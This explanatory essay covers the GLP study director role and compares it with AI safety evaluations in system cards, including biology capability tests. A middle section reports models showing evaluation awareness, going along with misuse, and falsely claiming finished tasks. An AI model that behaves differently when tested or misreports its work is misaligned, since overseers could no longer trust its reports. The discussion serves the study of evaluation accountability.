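# The study director in Good Laboratory Practice and who answers for AI safety evaluations

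## What is a GLP study, and what is an AI safety evaluation?

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of rules for laboratories that test the safety of chemicals, medicines and similar products. It applies when the results will go to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The rules govern how a laboratory plans, runs, records, reports and archives each study. They also require every study to have a study director, one named person who answers for the whole study.

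Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now test, for instance, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it deceives its users. GLP studies and AI safety evaluations both help decide whether a product is safe enough to release, and in both cases the company that wants to release the product usually pays for the test or runs it.

### What GLP covers

The international version of the rules comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. Its Principles of GLP, an annex to the *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), define GLP as a quality system that covers how "non-clinical health and environmental safety studies" are organised and the conditions under which laboratories carry them out. Non-clinical studies do not involve human patients, and often use rats, fish,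 bacteria or cells in a dish instead. A study is an experiment or set of experiments on a substance, intended to produce data for submission to a regulator. The substance may be part of a drug, a pesticide, a cosmetic, a veterinary medicine, a food or feed additive or an industrial chemical. The work may take place in a laboratory, a greenhouse or a field.

GLP leaves most of the scientific choices to others. If a company wants to sell a new weedkiller, for example, national authorities decide which safety data it must supply. The OECD's Test Guidelines, a separate collection of more than 160 agreed methods, set out how to perform a given type of test. GLP covers the conduct of the work: whether the laboratory wrote a plan beforehand, whether staff followed it, and whether an inspector can trace a number in the final report back to the entry someone made on the day. The regulator judges what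 the results mean for the product.

So a laboratory can comply fully with GLP and still answer a question that was not worth asking. This limit matters when comparing GLP with AI evaluations, because many disputes about those evaluations concern whether a test measures the right thing.

### Where the rules came from

In the 1970s FDA inspectors visited toxicology laboratories and found problems so severe that in many cases the agency could not rely on the studies, according to the FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1984), a later proposal to simplify the rules. Some of the work was careless and some was false. In the notorious case of Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large contract laboratory in Illinois, staff had fabricated data in animal studies. The FDA proposed GLP rules in November 1976 and issued the final version in December 1978. The Environmental Protection Agency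 (EPA), which regulates pesticides and industrial chemicals in the United States, followed with its own rules in 1983. Meanwhile an international group of experts wrote the OECD Principles, which the OECD's Council adopted in 1981 and revised in 1997. The 1981 decision also spread the rules, because it required member countries to accept one another's studies for assessment if the laboratory followed the Test Guidelines and GLP. Manufacturers therefore need not repeat a test for each market. Countries outside the OECD can also join the arrangement, which saves governments and industry more than 309 million euros a year, according to a 2019 estimate cited by the OECD.

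It is hard to say how common the bad studies had been. By 1984 the FDA had come to regard them as exceptions. Of the inspection reports it had evaluated since 1976, 72 percent showed few or no substantial departures from the rules, and 4 percent showed major ones. But all those inspections took place after the agency had started checking laboratories, so they are weak evidence about the years before.

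### Who takes part in a GLP study

The sponsor commissions the study, pays for it or submits it to the regulator. In the weedkiller example, the sponsor is the manufacturer. Test facility management runs the laboratory, supplies people and equipment, and appoints the study director. The study director is responsible for the overall conduct of the study and for its final report. Study staff dose the animals, take the measurements and record the raw data. Quality assurance (QA) staff, who must not take part in the study they inspect, check that the work follows GLP and report what they find to the study director and management. The regulator receives the report, may inspect the laboratory, and decides what the findings mean for the product.

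GLP has never required outside testing, so the sponsor and the laboratory can belong to the same company. Of the 425 American laboratories on the FDA's list in 1984, 165 belonged to sponsors, 174 were contractors, and universities and government ran the rest. A developer that tests its own AI model is in the same position as a chemical company with its own toxicology department, and testing in-house does not by itself put it below the GLP standard.

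US regulations define the study director in section 58.33 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 58.33), reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 21.58.33 Study director*. The study director must be a scientist or other professional with suitable education, training or experience. This person "has overall responsibility for the technical conduct of the study", and also for interpreting, analysing, documenting and reporting the results, and "represents the single point of study control". The EPA's rule for industrial chemicals, in the eCFR's *Organization and Personnel*, uses the same words, and the OECD Principles use nearly the same ones. In a study of any size, other people do most of the work, but the study director remains responsible for all of it.

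### What AI developers test for

An AI safety evaluation examines a model, often a large language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Developers run many kinds, and the two most relevant here are dangerous-capability evaluations and alignment evaluations.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The tester wants to know what the model can do at its best, so they may use a version without the usual safeguards. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, including when it may not expect anyone to check. It examines what the model tends to do when it has a choice.

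A score means little unless someone has stated beforehand what would count as worrying. Developers do this in a safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks they test for and how they respond to the results. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 as a guide for spotting progress in capability and planning how the company would respond.

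Both frameworks use thresholds. In cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI counts a model as "Critical" if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them at every level of severity. A model also counts as "Critical" if it can devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

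### A biology test

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a good example of a dangerous-capability evaluation. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and their results. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards.

Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people who have basic technical training make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new type.

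For CB-1, Anthropic ran three automated tests:

| Test | Level that Anthropic set as notable | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, on planning how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish | above 0.80 on each | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Multiple-choice virology questions with images | 0.221, the average score of human experts | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA fragments that slip past the screening of companies that make DNA to order | all five criteria met for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | all five met for 1 of 10 |

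Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities may cross CB-1, and it kept in place the protections that it already applied to earlier models.

The CB-2 decision rested much more on human opinion. Specialists worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that only an expert would catch.

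Anthropic also plans to retire the DNA test, because it increasingly doubts that a good score predicts whether the designs would work in a laboratory. A study director would recognise this problem but would not usually be free to drop the test, because the method in chemical testing normally comes from a guideline that many governments have agreed on. Anthropic developed several of its tests with outside firms, but it set the levels of concern itself and will decide when to drop a test.

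### A test of behaviour

To assess alignment, Anthropic relies heavily on what it calls an automated behavioural audit, in which AI models put the new model through many simulated situations and score its behaviour. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than Claude Opus 5, another recent model, but better than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It went along with human misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5. It was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim that it had finished a task.

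Unlike a rat in a toxicology study, a model may know that it is being tested, which casts doubt on a result like this. For a newer version released in November, Anthropic measured this awareness by looking at the model's internal workings during the audit (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, the readings linked an awareness of being in a test to a concrete choice that the model made, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Both figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, which objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. If that is right, a reader cannot tell how much to discount a good audit score.

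OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists alignment tests of whether the model respects warnings and restrictions, and whether it misleads a user when its search tool is broken. It also has sections on evaluations by two outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (a government organisation) and Apollo Research.

### From test run to release

Anthropic follows roughly this process. Staff test several snapshots, saved versions of the model from different points in its training. Some are "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, because refusing questions may lower a model's score below its real ability. The company then bases its final judgement of risk on the version it intends to release and the trend across the earlier snapshots. It publishes the system card alongside the model. At longer intervals, it also publishes a risk report covering all its models and the protections around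 them. Anthropic runs most of the evaluations in-house, and outside testers contribute to the judgement of risk and the launch decision.

A developer may still release a model that crosses a threshold. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. In response to that result, the company strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity, then released the model on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Results can also matter well before public release, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats use by the company's own staff as a separate stage with its own alignment testing.

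Somebody has to turn the scores into a decision, and outsiders cannot easily see how. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". He thinks Anthropic was right not to place Mythos 5.2 at CB-2, but he wants to know what number would have changed that decision. In one exercise for that model, no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. His complaint seems fair for CB-2, since the feasibility scores look reassuring but the time estimate does not. It is weaker for the virology tasks, where Anthropic stated a cut-off.

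The September card states its conclusions as "we judge" and "we have determined". Someone weighed the chemist's 0 against the two much higher ratings, and someone accepted virology scores that came partly from an earlier snapshot of the model. In a GLP study, the study director would sign and date the final report to accept responsibility for the validity of the data. Does a single person answer for the virology scores, for the behavioural audit, or for the finding that Astra had reached the Critical level?

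## Why did regulators insist on one responsible person?

Before the FDA proposed the job of study director in November 1976, none of its rules required anyone to answer for a whole toxicology study. Laboratories and manufacturers objected to parts of the job in 1976 and again in the 1980s. The FDA published its replies, so its reasons are fairly easy to follow.

### The proposal of 1976

Investigations and Congressional hearings had linked many of the bad studies to staff who were unqualified, too few or poorly supervised. The toxicologist Mary Ellen Cosenza tells this history in the opening chapter of a handbook from Brock, Mounho and Fu (2014), *The Role of the Study Director in Nonclinical Studies*. The FDA considered licensing laboratories, doing all the safety testing itself, or stationing full-time monitors on site, but decided instead to write rules for how laboratories run their own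 studies. The agency would therefore neither run the studies nor watch them full time, which may be part of why it wanted someone inside the laboratory who had been in charge throughout.

The FDA gave the public 120 days to comment and held hearings. It replied in December 1978 in a long preamble to the final rule. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that later quoted the preamble in a letter to the agency, counts 253 numbered items in it and attributes about half the comments to manufacturers and private laboratories. According to Cosenza, more than 50 comments dealt with the study director's responsibilities. Many called the role too broad or wanted to give parts of it to other people. More than 100 objected to the quality assurance unit, some because they thought it would interfere with study directors' scientific judgement.

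The FDA's 1976 draft made the study director responsible for scheduling staff, resources and facilities, but the agency relented and moved those duties to management in the final rule. This seems right, since a scientist can hardly answer for whether the company hires enough technicians. But the agency ruled out direction "by Committee" and kept the requirement for a single person with overall responsibility, whom the preamble described as the "Chief Scientist in charge of a study".

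From early on, the FDA wanted one person in charge of a study at any moment, but did not expect that person to see or do everything. In May 1979, a month before the rules took effect, it held briefings in three cities for about 800 people from laboratories, and it published its answers to their questions in *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979). The FDA said that a study could not have two directors at the same time, though a deputy could take charge while the director was on holiday. The director did not have to verify every observation personally, but had to make sure that the procedures would produce valid data.

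### "Coordinating" the study

In 1984 the FDA proposed to simplify the rules. It wanted to change only one phrase in the section on the study director, but several of the 33 comments it received objected to the whole section. The FDA answered these objections in the preamble to its final rule of September 1987.

One complaint was that the section did not clearly define what the director was responsible for. The agency referred back to its 1978 discussion and repeated that the director is the "single, fixed point of responsibility" for the overall conduct of a study. This did little to meet the complaint, which had some substance. The rule said that the director must assure that data are "accurately recorded and verified", and laboratory managers had taken this to mean that the director must personally watch each measurement. The agency had therefore proposed in 1984 to drop "and verified".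 Then a commenter argued that dropping it would dilute the director's responsibility, and the FDA kept the words and explained them. Normally the person who collects the data verifies them and a supervisor checks, while the director makes certain that everyone follows the agreed procedures. (Cosenza's chapter has the agency deleting the phrase in 1987, which is a mistake.)

Objectors also thought the wording required the director to be technically competent in every area of a study. The FDA said it had never intended this. The director of a long rat study may therefore be unable to read the pathologist's slides, yet must still sign for conclusions that rest on them. The agency's account of verification helps a little, because such a director can still check whether the pathologist was qualified and followed the procedure, though not whether the pathologist was right.

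One commenter objected that the director should be responsible only for "coordinating" the conduct, interpretation and reporting of the study. A coordinator would collect the chemist's results and the pathologist's report and put them together on time, and each specialist would answer for their own part. The FDA agreed that coordination is part of the job, but replied that if the director did nothing more, the study would have no fixed point of responsibility. This would compromise public protection unless the FDA made the laboratory employ another person to take that responsibility, which the agency considered an unnecessary burden.

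This reply works only if a study needs a fixed point of responsibility. The FDA based that premise on what its inspectors had seen. It said that unless one person is responsible for the proper conduct of a study, instructions may conflict and staff may carry out the protocol improperly.

The agency gave no cases and no count. By the end of the 1982 fiscal year it had evaluated reports of 710 inspections, but the figures it published in 1984 sort them by how serious the departures were, not by cause. Every study under the rules had needed a single director since June 1979, so inspectors had little to compare these studies with except older ones and laboratories that were breaking the rule. Their experience is decent evidence that divided control can go wrong in this way, but it is little help in estimating how often. The FDA nevertheless closed the matter by telling the objectors that they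 had supplied no new data.

### The international version

In October 1992, experts from regulators and laboratories in ten countries, including the United States, met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to work out what the OECD Principles meant for study directors. The OECD adopted their text in 1993 and revised it in 1999 as *The Role and Responsibilities of the Study Director in GLP Studies*. The document gives the FDA's reason in nearly the same words, saying experience has shown that, without one responsible person, staff may receive conflicting instructions and carry out the study plan poorly. Because it describes no other experience to support this, it is better read as agreement with the FDA than as separate evidence.

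The OECD stated more explicitly that a study can have only one director at a time, as the FDA had told laboratories in 1979. It also said that the director may delegate some duties, but not the ultimate responsibility.

The OECD document gives the study director a great deal of coordinating to do among managers, scientists and quality assurance staff. Unlike a coordinator, though, the director also draws the study's overall conclusions and should ultimately approve every decision that may affect its integrity.

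Industry seems to have come to accept the idea of one responsible person. When the FDA proposed in 2016 to give sponsors more duties, BIO (2017), the biotechnology industry's trade association, argued for keeping the single point of control. BIO had an interest in this position, because the alternative was more work for sponsors.

### One source of instructions

The argument for a single director rests on several claims, some stronger than others. The FDA and the OECD both put the danger of conflicting instructions first. If the rats on the highest dose begin to lose weight, the pathologist might tell the technicians to lower the dose so that the animals survive, while the chemist tells them to keep to the plan. If some cages then get one dose and some the other, the group's results may be useless.

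A committee could prevent this if technicians followed only its written decisions and the study plan settled most questions beforehand. But it would be slow to respond to problems such as rats falling ill at a weekend. The committee would probably let one member decide between meetings, and that member would be doing a good part of the study director's job.

Another way to avoid conflicting orders is to divide the study. In a pesticide residue trial, a field crew sprays a crop and collects samples, and a laboratory elsewhere measures how much pesticide remains. Around 1990 several groups that ran such trials asked the EPA to let them treat the field work and the laboratory work as separate studies, each with its own director. Nobody would have had two bosses, but the EPA still refused, which suggests that it was worried about more than conflicting instructions.

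### One place where information meets

Dull (1989), *Interpretation of the Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) Regulation*, is a memo that made one of the EPA's replies official policy for inspectors. The EPA wrote that with two directors, it could be hard to tell who was responsible while samples passed from one site to the other, or when the data had to be archived. Each director could also quickly approve changes to their own part of the protocol, but nobody could be sure that a change suited the purpose of the whole study. For instance, a field director might harvest two days early because of a storm. The decision would seem sensible to the crew, and the laboratory would measure the residue correctly, but the result would be for the wrong number of days after spraying.

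Someone has to know about both the storm and the residue figure, but that could be a committee rather than one person. A committee with a chemist, a field scientist and a statistician might notice the problem sooner than a director who is competent in only one of those areas. But it might miss the problem if each member assumes that another has read the field notes. A single director can be overloaded, so the OECD tells managers to consider a person's current workload before giving them another study.

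The commenter who wanted only a coordinator had a better case on instructions and information than the FDA acknowledged. A well-organised coordinator who received every report could pass on the committee's orders and notice the early harvest.

### One person to question afterwards

A coordinator would not answer for the result. The EPA considered this problem when a programme running about 200 research projects a year on minor uses of pesticides asked to have several directors per project. The programme's national headquarters coordinated the work but had no direct technical control at any site. In another letter that Dull circulated to inspectors, the EPA replied that the plan would compromise accountability, which it called one of the primary tenets of the rules.

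The EPA then suggested that the headquarters coordinators could themselves be the study directors. They would not have to take part in the work on site, and other people could direct the field and laboratory teams, as long as one person at headquarters planned and oversaw the project and took overall responsibility for it. The EPA's objection was to having nobody who answered for the whole project. It gave the same reason, in a letter that appears in Dull (1990), to a group that found it difficult to name one director for its studies of pesticides on hops. Several points of control, it wrote, mean that no individual has overall responsibility.

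A committee would have trouble answering for a study, even if it kept minutes, sent its chair to meet the inspector and had every member sign the report. If each member signs only for their own specialty, nobody has signed for the step from the separate results to the conclusion, where the early harvest could be missed. If five members each sign for everything, the laboratory has in effect appointed five study directors, when the FDA and the EPA would not accept even two, and they may give five different accounts of why the study left out two of the animals.

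Sole responsibility is also supposed to make the director careful before any inspector arrives. The OECD says that the director should sign only if satisfied that the report is a complete, true and accurate account of the study. A sole signatory who has a doubt cannot assume, as a committee member could, that someone else has looked into it. In my reading of the record, this is the best argument for naming one person, stronger than the one about conflicting instructions, but the regulators offered no measurements to support it.

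 Whether it makes studies more reliable is a separate, empirical matter.

The FDA's concern with later questioning also explains why it kept the study director responsible for archiving. Two of the comments on the 1984 proposal asked it to give that responsibility to management, which already had the raw data under its immediate control. The agency refused. It said the archived records are the lasting proof that a study was valid, and the person who controls the study should make certain that they are complete enough for someone to reconstruct it. The commenters had a point, because the director was answering for records that management held. The OECD document addresses this by making the director responsible for ensuring that the records reach the archive, and management responsible for them from then on.

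Answering for a study does not necessarily mean paying for its failures. The OECD leaves the director's legal liability to each country's own laws.

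## What does the study director do, from the study plan to the signed report?

American law sums up the study director's job in six duties, which appear in section 58.33 of the FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1987). The director must assure that:

- (a) the protocol (the American term for the study plan) and any change to it have the required approval, and staff follow it;
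- (b) staff accurately record and verify all experimental data, including responses that nobody anticipated;
- (c) staff note unforeseen circumstances that may affect the study's quality and integrity when they occur, then take corrective action and document it;
- (d) the test systems, meaning the animals, plants or cells under test, are the ones the protocol specifies;
- (e) everyone follows the GLP rules that apply;
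- (f) all raw data, documentation, protocols, specimens and final reports go to the archives during the study or at its close.

FindLaw's copy shows that the wording had not changed by January 2025. The EPA's rules for pesticide studies, in the eCFR's *Good Laboratory Practice Standards* (1989), list the same six duties.

All six duties are to "assure" that something is done, so a director can meet them without handling a test animal. Under duty (b), for example, the director must make certain that the data are checked, but need not witness every observation. The protocol or the laboratory's standard operating procedures (SOPs), its written instructions for routine tasks, set out these checks, which can be fairly light. The FDA said in its *1981 Questions & Answers* (1981), a digest of replies to laboratories, that a second person does not have to cosign raw data.

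### Appointment

Management must name the director before the study starts. The OECD expects a laboratory to have a written policy for choosing directors and their deputies, and training records that show which types of study each person is competent to direct. Training may include some time working in each discipline that a study involves. This gives a chemist, for example, some idea of what happens in the post-mortem room and whom to ask about it, though not a pathologist's expertise.

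Managers can consult the master schedule, the laboratory's running list of its studies, to judge whether a candidate has time for another study. In the United States, it shows each study's start date, current status, sponsor and director, among other things, so a manager can see how many studies someone already has under way. But it measures workload only roughly, since a two-year cancer study and a three-day skin test take up one line each. The OECD sets no maximum number of studies per director.

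The FDA does not allow the laboratory's chief executive to direct a study, because the head of quality assurance would then report to the person whose work they inspect.

### The signature that starts the study

In an invented example, a laboratory plans to give a new food preservative to 80 rats for 90 days, in four groups of 20. Group 1 will receive only corn oil. Groups 2, 3 and 4 will receive 50, 100 and 200 milligrams of preservative per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg) each day, mixed into the oil and delivered through a tube into the stomach. Management appoints a toxicologist as study director.

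She first gives the draft plan to quality assurance staff, who check that it contains everything GLP requires. Before any work begins, she also makes sure that management has committed enough people and equipment and that the preservative and the rats will be available. Then she signs and dates the plan. Under the American rules and the OECD's guidance, the date of her signature is the study initiation date. The rats receive their first dose later, on what the EPA calls the experimental start date.

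In 1981 the FDA admitted there was "a good deal of confusion" about dates, and told laboratories that for the master schedule a study began when management approved the protocol. In 1987, after a commenter asked for definitions, the FDA defined the start as the date the study director signs the protocol. On that date the study goes on the master schedule, and management must make sure that staff, facilities and materials are available as scheduled. Once the director has signed, anyone who wants to change the protocol must use the formal procedure.

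The change meant that a study could not start until one person had accepted it. A dated signature also records what the laboratory planned before it had any results, so a director cannot drop a measurement that turned out badly without disclosing it and giving a reason.

All study staff should have a copy of the plan before the first dose. Some countries also require the sponsor or management to sign it.

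### Reviewing the work

Once dosing begins, the director should look over the procedures and the data, including computer-generated data, and record what kind of reviews she does and how often. In the rat study, she might check the dosing sheets and body weights every week. Without such a record, an inspector would have only her word that she had done these reviews.

The study director must also ensure that the laboratory has tested its computer systems and that they suit the study. In 1987 several commenters asked the FDA to let a computer record replace handwritten data sheets as the official raw data, provided that someone had typed in the figures exactly and verified them. The agency refused, saying that the person typing often does not know the conditions in which a colleague took the measurement and may not understand the notes on the sheet. So when a weight looks odd, the director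 may have to check the handwritten sheet.

The study director must approve decisions that may affect the study's integrity, but not every decision in the animal room. A technician can replace a leaking water bottle without asking her, but should not move a rat to another group without her approval. She depends on staff to recognise the difference and contact her quickly, which is why the OECD stresses clear lines of communication.

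### Amendments and deviations

Studies rarely go exactly to plan, and the director handles departures as either amendments or deviations. An amendment is an intended change. It includes a number, the reason for the change and the director's dated signature, and goes to everyone who received the original plan. A deviation is an unintended departure. Anyone working on the study can write the first note about it, but the director should acknowledge, describe, explain and date it, and approve any corrective action. At a site away from the main laboratory, a principal investigator may do some of this. The director should also consider whether to ask other scientists how the deviation affects the study, and she reports it at the end of the study.

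The OECD and the FDA differ a little on the timing of amendments. The OECD says that an amendment should come before the change takes place, though it also allows one in response to an unexpected event that calls for significant action. In 1981, the FDA advised that the response to an unforeseen event should depend on whether it has a lasting effect. If staff weigh the animals a day late, it is enough to record this in the raw data and the final report. If the event leads to a systematic change in how they work, the protocol needs an amendment, which need not come in advance but should follow as rapidly as possible.

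The OECD's approach seems safer for planned changes. If a director could always sign an amendment after the change was made, she could present a mistake as intended. But in an animal-room emergency, staff may have to act before an amendment can be signed, and the FDA's version allows for that.

### Day 41

On day 41 of the invented study, a technician doses the 20 rats in group 3 and then picks up the bottle for group 4. It should hold 80 millilitres but is only a quarter full, while nothing is missing from group 3's bottle. The technician realises that group 3 has just had group 4's preparation, which is twice as strong, so each rat has received 200 mg/kg instead of 100.

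The technician stops and tells the supervisor, who telephones the study director. Somebody suggests skipping group 3's dose on day 42 to bring the average back to normal. The director refuses because a missed dose would not undo the high one and would be a second departure from the plan, this time deliberate. Group 3 will go back to 100 mg/kg the next morning. The laboratory makes up a fresh bottle for group 4, which gets the correct dose three hours late.

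She then asks the veterinarian and another toxicologist what the extra dose might do. Group 4 has taken 200 mg/kg daily for the previous 40 days without any sign of illness, so they doubt that one such dose will harm group 3. The veterinarian still wants the rats checked twice a day for three days. The director orders the checks for all four groups, so that nobody looks harder for illness in group 3 than in the others.

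She documents the mistake and her response to it differently. The double dose and the late dose are deviations. The technician writes down what happened, and the director adds her explanation and the date and keeps the note with the raw data. The extra checks are an intended change, so she signs Amendment 1 before they begin. She also wants a second person to read each bottle's label before dosing. She can require this for her own study through the same amendment, but she cannot change the laboratory's SOP on dosing, because the FDA reserves that decision for management.

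The laboratory found the mistake partly by luck. The FDA requires periodic chemical analysis of dosing mixtures, which can reveal a fault in the mixing equipment, but it would not have revealed this mistake because both bottles contained what their labels said. A record of how much of each mixture staff had used would show the problem, because one bottle was still full. But if the technician had then used group 3's bottle for group 4, each bottle would have lost the usual 60 millilitres and the records would have looked normal. The director could then have reviewed every sheet and signed an inaccurate report in good faith.

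### What the report says about it

When the last results are in, the director writes the final report or puts it together from other people's work. The FDA's *Records and Reports*, a chart of the American and OECD requirements, shows what the report must contain. The FDA's requirements include the methods, the statistical analysis, the conclusions, where the laboratory will store the records, and anything that could have made the data less reliable. The report must name the director, the other scientists and the supervisors, but not the technicians, even if one of them made a mistake.

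In the invented study, the passage about day 41 might read:

> On day 41 all 20 animals in group 3 received 200 mg/kg instead of 100 mg/kg, because a technician used the bottle prepared for group 4. Group 4 received its correct dose three hours late. Group 3 returned to 100 mg/kg on day 42. Extra checks on all groups (Amendment 1) found no signs of illness. The error raised group 3's total dose over the study by 1.1 percent. At the end of the study the pathologist found liver damage in group 4 but none in group 3. An excess dose is more likely to cause damage than to hide it. The study director therefore concludes that the error does not weaken the finding that 100 mg/kg a day caused no liver damage.

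Whether the dose was too high or too low affects what the study can conclude. If group 3 had shown slight liver damage, the director could not have been sure whether the daily dose or the single high one had caused it, and the report would have had to say so. If the group had received too little preservative for several weeks, its healthy livers would have been weaker evidence of safety. GLP requires the director to report the deviation, but the director also needs scientific judgement to work out how it affects the conclusion.

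The pathologist's signed report goes into the final report as an appendix. In 1987 the FDA said that only this signed report, not the pathologist's earlier notes, counts as raw data on the tissue slides, because diagnoses often change as the work goes on. The laboratory keeps the slides, so a second pathologist can re-examine them. If the pathologist first suspected damage in group 3 and later changed their mind, the official record might not show the change.

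### The signature that completes the study

The study is complete on the date the director signs the final report. The FDA said in 1981 that its rules do not require anyone to approve the report, and that the report becomes official once the director has signed and dated it. If a reviewer then wants something changed, the director has to make a formal amendment.

Under the OECD's guidance, the study director signs the report to confirm that it is complete, true and accurate, and to accept responsibility for the validity of the data. The report should also state how far the study complied with GLP, including any exceptions. The American rules require a signature but do not define what it means. In *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2016), a proposed revision of those rules, the FDA said that it agreed with the OECD. The revision does not seem to have taken effect,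 since in June 2026 the eCFR's *Scope* still had the old opening section, which the proposal would have widened.

"Responsibility for the validity of the data" could be read broadly or narrowly. Elsewhere in the same guidance, the OECD says that by signing, the director takes responsibility for carrying out the study in compliance with GLP and for representing the raw data accurately in the report. This is closer to what one person can know. The director of the rat study can check that the liver findings in her report match the pathologist's and that the slides came from the right animals, but she cannot vouch for each diagnosis. She still draws the study's overall conclusions, so she must be able to defend the claim that 100 mg/kg caused no liver damage.

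### Who signs for compliance

Regulators also want a statement of whether the study followed GLP. They disagree about who should sign it:

| Rules | Who signs the compliance statement | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, pesticides | the applicant, the sponsor and the study director | in the application |
| EPA, industrial chemicals | the sponsor and the study director | with the test results |
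| FDA | the sponsor | in the application |
| OECD | the study director | in the final report |

Under section 160.12 of the EPA's pesticide rules, the statement takes one of three forms. The signer can declare that the study followed the rules, describe in detail every way it departed from them, or declare that they did not sponsor or conduct the study and do not know whether it followed the rules. The third form would suit a company that relies on somebody else's old study, but hardly the study's own director. The EPA's rule for industrial chemicals, also in the eCFR, still requires the director's signature but not the applicant's.

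The FDA regards the compliance statement as the sponsor's job. The person who signs the product application can also sign the statement, and a single statement can cover all the safety studies in the application. A contract laboratory only has to tell the sponsor which of its practices did not follow GLP. Duty (e) makes the director of the preservative study responsible for compliance, but the FDA's rules don't require her to sign the statement, although she would have to sign one if she were testing a weedkiller for the EPA.

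The EPA's arrangement is better on this point, because it requires a signature from the person most likely to know what happened in the laboratory. The FDA seems to have come to a similar view, since its 2016 proposal would have kept the sponsor's statement and added one by the director in the final report.

The OECD has no standard format for the director's statement. In its FAQ, the OECD asks only that the statement make clear which aspects of the study followed the Principles, which did not, and what other standards, if any, the laboratory used. The double dose would not necessarily count as an exception, because it departed only from the study plan, and staff recorded and handled it as GLP requires. But if the laboratory had never measured whether the preservative was evenly mixed into the oil, it would have departed from GLP itself. The director would have to report that in the compliance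 statement and assess how it affected the study's validity.

### What the signature leaves open

The director's legal liability depends on national law, not on the signature alone. In the United States, for example, a false compliance statement to the EPA about a pesticide can lead to criminal prosecution.

It also doesn't decide what happens to the product. FDA inspectors check whether the laboratory followed the rules and whether the report matches the records, while reviewers at headquarters judge the science. The reviewers could accept every number in the preservative study and still refuse the product, perhaps because people would eat almost as much of the preservative as the amount that damaged the rats' livers. A study with faults can still count in a product's favour. The FDA said in 1981 that it rejects a study for breaking GLP only if the departures were serious enough to compromise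 the study's quality and integrity.

### Into the archive

The American rules' only deadline for the director to archive the study's materials is the close of the study, while the OECD asks that it be done in "a timely manner". The FDA's 2016 proposal would have allowed two weeks. The OECD has the director decide which materials someone would need to reconstruct the study. For day 41, these would include the dosing sheets, the deviation note and the record of how much liquid was left in each bottle.

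If the laboratory never submits the study to the FDA, it can dispose of the records two years after the completion date. If the study supports a marketing application, the laboratory must keep them until two years after the FDA approves the product or five years after the FDA receives the results, whichever comes first, unless another regulation requires longer. These periods are short for a preservative that people may eat for decades. The EPA's rules for industrial chemicals require ten years in many cases.

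If the laboratory abandons a study, the director still has to account for it. The FDA expects a short final report that gives the reasons. The OECD requires an amendment to the study plan explaining why the work stopped, and some national authorities also expect a summary of the key findings up to that point.

### When the director is away or leaves

In practice, a study director can take a short holiday without a formal replacement as long as staff can reach her, although the OECD concedes that in theory she could fulfil the role only by being present all the time. If a critical phase falls in that period, the laboratory can move it, delegate it temporarily to competent staff, or appoint a replacement. Management decides whether to delegate or replace, and puts the decision in writing. For a longer absence, it should name a new director. When the original director returns, she must find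 out as soon as practicable whether anyone departed from GLP while she was away, and document any departures.

If a director resigns halfway through a study, management must replace them promptly. The new director, with help from quality assurance, checks whether the study has complied with GLP so far. The OECD recommends writing down the results in case the review finds problems. The review protects the new director, who will eventually sign for weeks of dosing done before they took over.

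Inspectors need to be able to tell who was in charge of a study on a given day. The FDA requires the study records to identify any acting or deputy director. Until 1987, it also required management to record the replacement of a study director as raw data. It dropped this requirement, over one commenter's objection, because replacing the director already means documented changes to the master schedule, which lists the director's name, and to the protocol, which has the director's dated signature.

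A director may also leave after the study is complete. Suppose a year after the preservative report, a regulator asks how the laboratory prepared the fresh bottle for group 4 on day 41, which the report did not explain. The original director has moved to another company. In an answer posted on 10 August 2026, the OECD said that a newly appointed study director should then sign the amendment to the report, which should state that the original director is no longer at the laboratory.

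The amendment must justify the change and show the original passage beside the new one. It also needs a statement by the director on the changes' compliance with GLP, and a signed statement from quality assurance, who inspect an amendment in the same way as a report. The laboratory should send it promptly to the sponsor, who submits it to the regulator. A laboratory can reformat a report to suit a particular regulator without amending it, but a substantial addition, such as missing detail about the methods, may well need a formal amendment.

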